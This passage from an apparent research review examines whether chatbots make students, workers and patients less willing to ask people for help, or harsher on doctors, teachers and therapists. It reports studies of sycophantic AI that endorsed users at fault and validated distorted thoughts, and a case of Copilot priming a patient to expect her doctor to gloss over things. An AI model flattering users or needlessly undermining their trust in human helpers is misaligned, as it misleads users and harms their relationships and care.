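A large company could fill this gap fairly easily. It could give a random half of its customers AI service for several months while people continued to serve the other half. A person would then answer everyone's next enquiry, after the same delay for both groups, and customers would rate that person. The enquiries would have to be equally difficult in both groups, since AI usually leaves staff with the harder ones. The most informative ratings would come from customers whose AI service had gone well, because frustration with a bad chatbot couldn't explain lower ratings from them.

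## Do students and workers ask people for less help, and judge that help more harshly?

Students and office workers seem to ask people for less help once they have AI, at least with some kinds of question. There is much less evidence that they judge the help they still get more harshly. A large trial of AI in university courses found no clear change in how students rated their courses and teachers, and the most detailed study of office workers didn't measure what they expect from a colleague's help.

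### The costs of asking

Someone who asks for help may look incompetent, feel they owe a favour, or worry about taking up the helper's time. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between these drawbacks and the benefits of help as the help-seeker's dilemma. A chatbot removes most of the drawbacks. One student in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) said that with a person she had to read their tone and notice whether they were in a rush, but with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite".

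Suppose a student values a classmate's explanation at 7 and a chatbot's at 5. If waiting and awkwardness subtract 3 from the value of asking the classmate, and asking the chatbot has neither drawback, the classmate's help is worth 4 to her and the chatbot's is still worth 5. She will ask her classmate less often, even though she still thinks the classmate explains things better. Another student in the same study found help from friends more comforting, but with ChatGPT available, he often felt it was no longer worth the trouble of asking.

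### Classmates who say "ask ChatGPT"

Hou and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said AI now often played a part when students asked each other for help. Some helpers put a classmate's question to ChatGPT and passed on the answer, while others told the classmate to ask ChatGPT themselves. One student said that if you admit you're struggling, someone will probably tell you to "just ChatGPT that instead".

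In these cases, the helpers now seem to think a classmate should try AI before bothering them, and they may have become less tolerant of questions. A student who gets this reply has less reason to ask again, but that doesn't make her less tolerant of her classmates.

Eleven of the students had noticed effects on their wider community, such as isolation. One said her classes' group chats used to be full of homework questions but had gone quiet. Hou and colleagues call these changes anecdotal, and students were often describing other people. One student said his peers had become less social but thought AI had affected him "only a little bit".

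### Empty office hours

Teachers describe a similar decline. Most of the computing instructors in *To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of how they set rules on AI, had noticed changes in things like office-hour visits, forum posts and teamwork. Some students apparently avoided these out of shame, because asking for help might reveal how much they had used AI. *Oversight in Action* (2024) reports that students posted less on the forum of a large programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, after the course introduced an AI assistant.

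*A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (Bray, 2024) reports the steepest fall. Bray, who teaches at a business school, had about six visits a week to his office hours in 2022 and about three a quarter in 2023. After several weeks without a visitor, he quietly stopped logging in, and nobody seemed to notice. But his students had more reason than most to turn to AI, because he had redesigned the course around ChatGPT and stopped hiring human tutors so that students would practise using it.

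Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, give figures for a programming course at Virginia Tech. Dividing them by the number of students gives these rates:

| Semester | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

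Visits rose again in autumn 2025, when the course first allowed students to use AI. The rise may have had little to do with AI, because that semester students also had to come to office hours to look through their marked tests, and they could now retake those tests. Still, some students said they preferred to ask a person. One went to office hours because it was "much more helpful to talk to someone face to face".

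*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* (2025), a survey of computing students at several institutions, found that AI had become a more common source of help in 2023–24, but that its rise seemed to have levelled off. Students mentioned using it when their teacher was unavailable or had not explained something clearly.

### Do students rate their teachers lower?

If AI made students much harder to please, their ratings of teachers should fall. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as tutors that set practice questions and coaches that gave hints. The researchers then randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which got them at least a term later.

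Classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher in supervised exams. Their ratings of the course or the instructor fell by 0.11 standard deviations compared with the other classes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.10, so the tools may have had no effect on ratings or lowered them modestly.

This is some evidence against a large, general rise in standards, but it doesn't rule one out. Students in the other classes could use ChatGPT on their own, so the trial measured the effect of adding a teacher's AI to whatever students already used. Students may also have credited their teachers for the tools or for how much they learned, which could have hidden a stricter standard. A student who now resents waiting half a day for an email may also still give the course a top rating.

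In autumn 2024, students in a Virginia Tech course gave their instructors an average of 4.7 out of 6 on questions about caring, including whether the instructor was willing to help. A year later, when the course allowed AI, the average was 5.3. Ellis and colleagues had no comparison group, and they think the retakes and a less suspicious attitude to AI may have made instructors seem kinder. But the ratings do show that students can use a tireless helper openly and still find their teachers caring.

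Asking students directly whether AI has made them impatient can also fail to show whether they are less patient with people, since a student can lose patience with algebra but not with the teacher. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, mostly students, and asked about their patience "to struggle with problems". Many reported having less of it since they began using AI.

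### Stack Overflow and Reddit

The sharpest fall in questions was at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Users asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, 99.3% fewer than in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

AI can't explain all of Stack Overflow's decline, which began around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. An early study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023), compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to replace, and estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting by 15.6% in its first six months. The later fall was much steeper. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports a 78% drop in the year to December 2025 and attributes it to AI assistants built into code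 editors.

The experts' manner may have been another reason people left Stack Overflow. Programmers had complained for years about curt replies and strict moderation there, and a chatbot doesn't scold anyone for asking a question someone has already asked. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the people who left were mostly newer users, and this would fit if beginners were tired of being scolded. But beginners also ask the easiest questions, which AI answers best, so this pattern can't show how much the experts' manner mattered. Researchers would have to ask former users, and even those who blamed the experts might have found them just as rude before they had an alternative.

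The 2023 study also has a little evidence on how people judged each other's posts. Stack Overflow users can vote posts up or down, and their voting didn't change significantly in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. The people who stayed don't seem to have become harsher, though those who had become harder to please may have left.

The number of questions people ask each other did not fall everywhere. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on topics such as law or money, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting. (This is a different Ibrahim from the one who led the three-week study of sycophantic AI.) In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative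 fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether AI-written posts could be hiding a fall in human ones, and found too few to make that likely.

They then ran the same analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found changes as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, because some kinds of community had been growing or shrinking for years. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate.

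The office-hours figures have the same weakness. Neither Bray nor Ellis and colleagues had a comparison group, so some of the decline they saw might have happened without AI. A gradual decline unrelated to AI is a less convincing explanation for Stack Overflow, where most of the remaining questions disappeared within a single year.

### Asking a colleague

Chow and colleagues studied whether using AI for a task makes office workers less likely to ask a colleague about it. They recruited 248 American knowledge workers who used AI at work at least a few times a week. Each rated roughly ten situations in an imaginary company, for a total of 2,444 ratings. In every situation, the participant was preparing part of a presentation due that day while a colleague worked on another part. The participant had done the task either with AI or without it.

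After each description, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback. The average of these three ratings was 0.24 points lower when they had used AI. The size of the drop depended on the task:

| Task | Change when the worker had used AI | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas for new products | −0.41 | Yes |
| Improving a draft | −0.26 | Yes |
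| Checking one's own view of a past project | −0.17 | No |
| Searching for competitors' products | −0.12 | No |

Without AI, participants wanted a colleague's help with brainstorming almost as much as they wanted reassurance about a past project, but with AI, they wanted it about as little as they wanted help with a search. Chow and colleagues suggest that a polished list of ideas from an AI can look finished because it is hard to tell when such a list is good enough. Some participants also thought AI's ideas were better, and one described AI as "much more reliable and better sourced than my coworkers".

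AI made less difference to the other two tasks, perhaps for opposite reasons. Participants were already reluctant to bother a colleague with a search. For reassurance about a past project, they valued someone who had been there and knew things the AI didn't.

Intended help-seeking fell much more when colleagues could not see the AI being used. In some descriptions, the worker used AI in a private chat, and in others, in a workspace that colleagues could read. Intended help-seeking was 0.31 points lower with the private chat than with the shared workspace. Since about half of the AI descriptions were of each kind, the overall drop of 0.24 points works out at roughly 0.39 for private use and 0.09 for visible use.

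This suggests that the burden of asking explains much of the drop in help-seeking. The AI was equally capable in both cases, so if it reduced help-seeking only by making colleagues seem less useful, it shouldn't have mattered whether colleagues could see the chat. Participants said that a colleague who could see it would already know the background and could tell that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. By contrast, it made no clear difference whether the AI did the whole task or only assisted, or whether it had access to the company's own documents.

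The study measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations, and they might behave differently with a real colleague and deadline. Participants also rated situations both with and without AI, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China (Yu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), in which those who worked more with AI sought less help. That survey concerned real jobs, but it is weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

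### When a colleague says "I don't know"

One participant wrote, "It's not that I wouldn't value the colleague assistance", and explained that they would need it less. AI seems to have given this worker an alternative to colleagues without changing the standard they judged colleagues by.

Chow and colleagues speculate that people's standards for help from colleagues could change too. An AI will almost always try to produce an answer, so people who are used to it may come to see a colleague's "I don't know" as a fault. They may also expect colleagues to make sense of a vague or badly written request, as a chatbot does. The researchers didn't test either idea. They asked participants whether they would go to a colleague, and never described a colleague who had no answer.

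The speculation is plausible, but experience with AI could also have the opposite effect. "I don't know" can be useful because it may mean that a question needs more thought or a different expert. A worker who has wasted an afternoon on a chatbot's confident wrong answer might be grateful to a colleague who admits ignorance. This may depend on whether people notice AI's mistakes, since those who rarely check its answers would have little reason to appreciate a colleague's honesty.

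### AI users who help more

Working with AI may also make people more helpful. *No Person Is an Island* (Tang and colleagues, 2023) found that employees who often used AI at work tended to be lonelier and sleep worse. But they also felt a greater need for contact with other people, which led them to help their colleagues more, according to Chow and colleagues' summary. The paper appeared about six months after ChatGPT's release, so most of its participants probably used older kinds of AI that couldn't offer much conversation. A chatbot might satisfy some of the need for contact that led them to help.

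Helping others more might make people more tolerant of those who help them, because someone who has just spent an hour on a colleague's spreadsheet knows why help can be slow. But people helping more doesn't show that they have become more tolerant.

### Fewer questions, but harder ones

Asking people for help less often could itself raise the standard they have to meet. In the earlier comparison-level example, a woman had one AI whose help was worth 8 and four people whose help was worth 5 each, so her standard was the average, 5.6. If she stops asking two of those people and they drop out of the average, her standard rises to 6, even though nobody's help has got worse.

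She would also have fewer chances to learn what human help is like. A student who never emails her teacher doesn't find out that half a day is a normal wait, or that a teacher can offer things she wouldn't have thought to ask for. One student Hou and colleagues interviewed said that in conversation with people "you can get knowledge that you weren't really intending to get". Someone who has rarely had that experience may judge teachers mainly on speed and clarity, where chatbots do well. This should matter most for new students, who have no earlier experience of university teachers.

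Data from Stack Overflow support the earlier suggestion that the questions that still reach people will be harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort a sample of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Between the period before ChatGPT and three years after its release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

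Human helpers could look slower if AI answers the easy questions. Suppose a teaching assistant takes 5 minutes to answer an easy question and 60 to answer a hard one. With eight easy questions and two hard ones, the average is 16 minutes. If AI answers six of the easy ones, the teaching assistant's average rises to 32.5 minutes.

But the assistant's total work falls from 160 minutes to 130, which leaves half an hour for the students who still need help. A student in Li and colleagues' trial was pleased not to have to go to office hours "for every single minuscule question", and this may well have pleased the teacher too. On Stack Overflow, even the number of advanced questions has probably fallen, because the total number of questions fell by much more than the advanced share rose.

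People may also ask better questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* reports that an earlier study by Gallea found questions became better documented and more complex after ChatGPT's release. A well-documented question is easier to answer, so the asker may get a quicker and more useful reply.

AI can make questions harder to answer, though. One instructor in *To Police or to Guide* described students who brought in code they couldn't explain, probably because AI had written it. The instructor had to work out what the code did before helping. The visible workspaces that encouraged people to ask colleagues could cause similar trouble. Chow and colleagues warn that a worker could tag a colleague into a long AI chat and leave them to find the problem. The colleague would then need longer to answer, even though the question was easier to ask.

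## Do patients hold doctors, therapists and carers to a new standard?

While a student can often turn to a chatbot instead of a teacher, a patient usually still needs a doctor, because a chatbot can't take blood or operate. If AI raises patients' standards, many will keep seeing doctors who disappoint them. The evidence on whether AI is raising those standards is thin and mixed. In one large trial, patients who were offered a chatbot before a hospital visit seemed slightly less satisfied with the doctor, but in another, patients who used one were much more satisfied.

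Higher standards would also be especially hard to meet in care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a worsening shortage of primary care doctors in virtually every country, along with rising burnout. Suppose a doctor sees 40 patients a day for nine minutes each, which takes six hours. To give each patient three more minutes, the doctor, unlike a chatbot, would have to work another two hours or see ten fewer patients.

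### Do chatbots seem kinder than doctors?

In the best-known comparison, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2023, health professionals rated doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from social media. They judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

Later studies mostly found the same. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, and 13 favoured AI on empathy. Thirteen had usable data, and pooling them gave a difference of 0.87 standard deviations in AI's favour. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI answer would seem more empathic than a random human one about 73% of the time.

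However, all the raters judged written text, so a doctor's tone of voice could not affect their ratings. Most raters were clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, and only one study used a validated empathy questionnaire. Length may also explain part of AI's advantage. In a study of plastic surgery staff, ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathic than the staff's, but its brief answers did not clearly differ from theirs in empathy.

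Patients themselves don't always prefer AI:

- In *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, 292 urology patients tried a chatbot and mostly found it useful, but they still rated urologists higher for understandable answers.
- In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel found doctors and a chatbot about equally trustworthy when they explained things to cancer patients. When the messages involved medical decisions, the panel rated 49% of the chatbot's answers as slightly trustworthy or worse, compared with 7% of the doctors'.

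These studies show that AI can seem more patient and caring than a clinician, at least in writing. But the raters were comparing two sets of answers, not reporting on a visit to a doctor, so the studies don't show that people who use AI then judge their own doctors more harshly.

### Seeing the doctor after the chatbot

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. At a public hospital in Sichuan, China, the researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot when they booked an appointment, typically a day before the visit. Patients could describe their symptoms to it and get advice, but only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and most conversations consisted of one message and one reply.

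In a survey after the visit, 83.3% of patients who had been offered the chatbot said they were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others. After adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, the researchers estimated these effects of the offer:

| Share of patients who | Change, in percentage points | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Were very satisfied | −3.2 | Not clear |
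| Found communication very smooth | −3.5 | Weak (p < 0.10) |
| Intended to follow the advice fully | −4.1 | Clear (p < 0.05) |

The true effect on satisfaction could plausibly be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 1. About 11% of patients offered the chatbot answered the survey, compared with about 14% of other patients who saw the same doctors, so the two groups of respondents may also have differed in other ways.

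The size of the effect is also puzzling. The offer presumably didn't affect patients who ignored it. If 17% of the respondents had used the chatbot, the share of users who were very satisfied would have had to fall by about 19 points to lower the whole group's figure by 3.2 points. That is a large drop for one short exchange with a machine. Chatbot users may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would make the required drop smaller, or the result may be partly due to chance.

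Chen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have changed what patients expected, such as how much the doctor would explain. They didn't measure expectations, and other explanations are at least as plausible. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines, so patients may have been less willing to follow the doctor's advice because it conflicted with the chatbot's. Doctors also prescribed medicines less often to patients who had been offered the chatbot, and some of these patients may have been unhappy to leave without a prescription. The researchers also cite earlier work in which doctors were less polite to patients who seemed knowledgeable. If that happened here, patients would be reacting to worse treatment, and their standards may not have changed.

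If a changed standard was responsible, contrast is a better explanation than a comparison level built up over years, since most users had only one exchange with the chatbot shortly before the visit. Patients offered the chatbot were still as likely as others to attend, buy their medicines and complete their tests, and about as likely to make another visit between three and six months later.

### When the doctor gets the chatbot's notes

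In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a trial with 2,069 patients and people accompanying them at two hospitals in western China. Some talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist. The chatbot asked about their medical history and wrote a report, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds.

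| Average | Used the chatbot alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with the doctor | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.36 |

Patients who had just used a chatbot got less of the doctor's time but found the doctor more attentive. The difference in satisfaction works out to d = 0.68, more than three times the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sycophantic AI and social satisfaction. But patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and some may have been rating the whole experience, not just the doctor. Including time with the chatbot, those who used it had more than six and a half minutes to talk about their problem, while the others had less than four and a half.

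The most obvious difference between the trials is that Tao and colleagues gave the chatbot's report to the doctor, while in Sichuan it was up to patients to pass on what they had learned. A doctor who has read a report can skip the routine questions and respond to the patient's worries. This looks like the relief mechanism, which could hide a smaller rise in patients' standards.

In a study of 100 patients at a Boston clinic, Brodeur and colleagues also gave doctors the chatbot's notes. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after they used the chatbot and were still better after they saw the doctor. Several doctors said these patients arrived with clearer stories, which made it quicker to build rapport. Some of the 20 patients interviewed said the chatbot had helped the later visit and increased their trust. But the study had no comparison group and didn't track attitudes to doctors.

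### Waiting for a reply to a message

Long before chatbots, patients were writing to their clinics outside working hours. In *An Internet-Based Patient-Provider Communication System*, a 2005 trial, 73% of patients' messages through an online portal arrived when the clinic was closed. Patients with the portal were more satisfied with the clinic's communication than those without it, so a more convenient service doesn't necessarily make people harder to please. However, the portal put patients in touch with the clinic's own staff, whereas a chatbot may only make the staff seem slow by comparison.

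None of the three recent studies of doctors' visits measured whether chatbot users now expect faster replies. An older study, *Responding effectively to adult mental health patient feedback in an online environment*, reports that a mental health patient working with the researchers and other participants thought organisations should ideally answer online feedback within three days, and that seven days was acceptable. Those figures are the two ends of a zone of tolerance. People probably want medical questions answered sooner than comments about a service, but researchers could still ask patients for their ideal and acceptable reply times before and after they start using a chatbot.

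Patients sometimes complain about the content of a doctor's reply rather than its speed. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer, asked her doctor how much protein she should eat to strengthen her bones. She received advice to stop smoking, though she doesn't smoke, and to eat "adequate protein". ChatGPT gave her a figure in grams within seconds. She then wrote to the doctor, "I can get more information from ChatGPT than I can from you."

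ChatGPT clearly gave Goldberg a comparison to use in her complaint. But AI may not have set the standard she was applying. She was already frustrated when she turned to the chatbot, and a reply that ignored her question would have annoyed many people in 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

### Therapy between sessions

Therapy clients often wait a week between appointments. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, reported by Scientific American, 35% said they had patients who used AI as an additional therapist.

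Some people who have tried both AI and human therapy rate AI highly. According to DistilINFO, a health technology site, a 2025 study by Rousmaniere and colleagues found that 87% of people who used AI for mental health support had also had human therapy. Nearly three quarters of those rated AI as equal to or better than their therapist. But people who disliked AI would mostly have stopped using it and so been left out of this group. Some of those who remained may also have turned to AI because their therapy had gone badly. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared written answers from AI and therapists. Only 9% of its participants moderately preferred AI, and about 16% liked the two equally.

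A client can also value a chatbot at midnight without blaming the therapist for being unavailable. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study that combined group therapy with a chatbot, students liked being able to get a reply late at night. One used the chatbot only in the evening and at night, "when you can't go to a therapist". This student seems to accept the therapist's absence, as people do when they hold humans and machines to separate standards.

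Other clients use AI to get more out of their sessions. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that people used ChatGPT to decide what to raise with their therapist and to practise exercises at home. A client who has already decided what to raise may find the therapist more helpful, because less of the session goes to choosing a topic.

The bigger risk may be to clients' tolerance for disagreement. PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* describes the worry that chatbots validate distorted thoughts that a therapist would question. A client whose chatbot has agreed all week that her brother is impossible may feel unsupported when her therapist asks what she said to him first. Ibrahim and colleagues found results that make this plausible, but they asked about people's social lives in general, and a client may accept more questioning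 from a therapist than from a friend. The figures on how many clients use or prefer AI don't show whether clients' opinions of the same therapist changed.

### Carers and companion devices

Some older people have a talking companion device as well as a human carer. None of the trials above included such devices, so they do not show whether the devices change what people expect of carers.

The theories predict different effects for different parts of the job. Suppose a man with dementia asks what day it is 30 times in an afternoon. A device can answer cheerfully every time, and his daughter may start to notice when a care worker sighs before answering. But a device that only talks can't help him to the toilet, so it gives the daughter no new standard for that task. If she compares the device and the care worker only on patience, she may undervalue the work that only the care worker can do.

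The daughter may also be the one who looks after him at night. If the device answers half of his questions, she may have more patience for the rest and more sympathy for the care worker. Studies should therefore survey the older people themselves and separate relatives who do some of the caring from those who only visit.

### What clinicians report

Several clinicians have described patients who compare them with a chatbot. These are case reports, so they don't show how common such comparisons are, and they give the clinician's view of what the patient thinks.

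Stingl and Kaplan (2026), in *How generative AI in health care is changing patient expectations*, argue that patients are now "benchmarking clinicians against AI". Stingl, a resident doctor at Stanford, has repeatedly heard patients say versions of "That's reassuring. ChatGPT said the same thing." These patients are comparing the two to check whether they agree, and they sound pleased with the doctor. Stingl and Kaplan also mention patients who leave a visit without asking their questions and put them to a chatbot instead. If those patients were dissatisfied, their doctors might never learn of it.

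In The Inquirer's *Patients' use of AI chatbots makes sense, but tread carefully*, primary care doctor Jeffrey Millstein describes a woman with chronic abdominal pain who brought a chatbot called Astrid to her appointment. Astrid answered simple questions faster than the clinic's portal did and reminded her what to ask him. Millstein felt "humbled, curious, and dismayed", but he doesn't report that she complained about him. She still came to the appointment, which is consistent with Astrid being an addition to her care rather than a new standard for it.

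Lazarus (2026), in *Patients are turning to AI because doctors lack time*, retells the story of an emergency doctor who, as a patient herself, wanted to discuss her test results. Her physician's office told her that a phone call would require another appointment, so she asked ChatGPT, whose answers seemed patient and unhurried. She says she now tries to listen for what is behind her own patients' questions, and the experience seems to have made her more patient as a doctor.

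Doctors may also feel pressure to sound as sure as a chatbot. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) argues that patients may come to expect a chatbot's polish and responsiveness from people, and that admitting uncertainty may start to seem less legitimate. The paper offers no data on patients. But this pressure is more dangerous for doctors than for office workers, because a doctor who feels unable to say "I don't know" may order a needless test or give a confident wrong diagnosis.

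Doctors could also get worse at difficult conversations if patients have them with chatbots instead. Matthew DeCamp and colleagues studied patients who used Livi, a chatbot on a Colorado health system's portal. Some asked it about mental health or unpaid bills because it seemed less judgmental than a person, though they wanted diagnoses to come from people. DeCamp warns of "deskilling" in an interview for *How Are Patients Using Healthcare Chatbots?* (Hastings, 2025). If he is right, patients could become less satisfied with how doctors handle these conversations without expecting any more than before.

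### Patients who had been dismissed

Some patients who become more demanding may previously have asked for too little. Michelle Martin, a professor of social work, told the New York Times that from the age of 40 she increasingly felt doctors were ignoring her symptoms, and that she began to "check out" of her health care. She used ChatGPT to understand medical research and learn the terms she needed to challenge doctors who brushed her off. Her standards may well have risen, perhaps rightly. She also became more involved in her care, while the usual worry is that people with high standards will withdraw.

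Some doctors welcome patients like this. Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI, PBS reports. In the Sichuan trial, doctors were somewhat more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly if some of those patients had been offered the chatbot (24.8% compared with 19.4%), but the trial included so few doctors that this could be chance.

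Using AI can even remind people why they need a doctor. Newly diagnosed cancer patients interviewed for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* judged chatbots' answers against what their doctors said and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted.

But a chatbot can also lead patients to expect poor care. When Catherine Rawson asked Microsoft's Copilot about a heart test, it offered to help her write questions for her appointment to "make sure they don't gloss over anything". Nothing in the report suggests that her doctor had glossed over anything, and the doctor later confirmed the chatbot's reading of the test. Advice like this could make a patient expect less from her doctor while raising the standard she thinks the doctor should meet. She might then take an ordinary short answer as a sign of neglect.

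Patients can find it hard to tell a dismissive doctor from one who is right. Benjamin Tolchin, a neurologist and bioethicist at Yale, consulted on the case of an older woman who was struggling to breathe. Her doctors believed fluid was building up in her lungs and recommended a drug to remove it. A relative wanted to follow ChatGPT's advice and give her more fluids, which Tolchin said could have been life-threatening. When the hospital refused, the family took her to another, which also refused.

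## Should AI assistants be designed to keep expectations of people from rising?

Michelle Martin used ChatGPT to challenge doctors who had dismissed her. The family in Benjamin Tolchin's case used it to resist doctors who seem to have been right. Keeping chatbots from raising patients' expectations would protect the doctors in both cases, so a general policy of holding expectations down would be a mistake. But there are good reasons for narrower rules, especially against flattery.

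### What people learn from friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends the discomfort of dealing with people in her 2026 *Science* commentary, *In defense of social friction*. When you ask a friend for advice about a quarrel, the friend may disagree with you or point out that you started it. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She thinks people who get distorted feedback become worse at handling social situations.

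Chatbots do often leave this friction out. Perry was commenting on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault in a conflict. The test used posts whose writers most human readers had blamed, including someone who had left rubbish in a park without bins. The models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time. Stanford Report (2026) gives another example, in which a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model was more generous than most friends would have been, attributing this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

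Perry's argument is about disagreement, and it doesn't apply well to waiting. A student who asks her teacher a question at midnight and gets the answer at noon learns roughly how long teachers take, but little else. Some friction also teaches the wrong lesson, as when beginners scolded by experts on Stack Overflow may have learned mainly to stop asking. So Perry gives designers a good reason to build chatbots that disagree when the user is wrong, but hardly any reason to make them slow.

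### The cost to human helpers

When a user's standards rise, someone else has to meet them. If a student who will no longer wait more than 8 hours emails her teacher at 10 p.m., the teacher has to answer by 6 a.m. to satisfy her. The teacher gets none of the chatbot's benefit and never agreed to the new limit. Helpers in this position may suffer stress or abuse, and some may leave the job, while friends can stop answering.

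There is some evidence that dealing with AI makes people harsher on human work. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants in total. Everyone chatted with the same model, GPT-4, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI wrote to it more demandingly and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). Gu and colleagues call this "norm leakage", meaning that people carry habits from talking to AI into their dealings with people.

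The model was the same in both groups, so its speed and patience can't explain the difference, and making chatbots less capable might not help. It is also unclear which group changed, because believing they had met Alex may have made people in the other group kinder. A harsh private judgment does a helper little harm unless it leads to a complaint, a bad rating or a rude remark.

It is also uncertain whether human helpers lose overall. Customers were more polite to support agents who had AI assistance, and a chatbot can take over some of the most tiring requests. Even *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, which predicts that people will stop seeking and giving empathy, acknowledges that asking someone for empathy often imposes on them.

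Some of the pressure may also come from helpers themselves. Giurge and Bohns found that people tend to overestimate how quickly others want an answer. Redesigning the chatbot wouldn't help a teacher who answers emails at midnight for that reason.

### Small changes that nobody chose

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects on individuals matter when an AI has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose one person in ten is dissatisfied enough with other people to stop making plans with them. If AI lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, and satisfaction followed a bell curve, the share would rise from 10% to about 14%, or about 4 million more people among 100 million users. An effect half as large would add about 2 million.

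But if a chatbot makes each user slightly less lonely, that benefit also adds up to a great deal across many users. If ordinary chatbots have no effect on satisfaction, the total effect is zero however many people use them. The number of users is a good reason to run better studies and take easy precautions now, but we can't tell from it whether AI does more harm than good.

Perry worries that "we're not really aware of these dangers." A harm would be less troubling if users had knowingly accepted it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' final study, most people preferred the sycophantic AI even after trying two alternatives, so the researchers doubt that offering a choice of AI personalities will be enough. They think prevention will depend mainly on the companies that make the models.

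However, nobody warned those participants that the AI they liked might make their friends less satisfying, and they might have chosen differently if they had known. Ibrahim and colleagues list such warnings among the things researchers still need to test. People can also misjudge the benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that users underestimate how much an AI companion relieves their loneliness. Telling people about both the risks and the benefits would be a fairer first step than deciding for them.

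### The case for empathic AI

The best-known defence of tireless AI is *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. They ask how an AI's expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them, setting aside whether the AI can feel empathy. People get tired of empathising, withhold empathy from strangers and favour their own group, but the researchers saw none of these failings when they gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments. People also tell machines things they would be embarrassed to tell a person.

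Inzlicht and colleagues ran those tests informally, on a version of ChatGPT that is now about three years old. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) later explained that the paper was meant less to promote AI than to answer critics, especially Perry. It is best read as a reply to the view that a machine's sympathy must be worthless.

Paul Bloom, a psychologist and one of Inzlicht's co-authors, gives the most persuasive example in Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025). He imagines an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits. A chatbot "would talk to you for hours and hours", he says, even as you repeat yourself. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* cites a Stanford study of young adults who used Replika, 3% of whom said the chatbot had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts.

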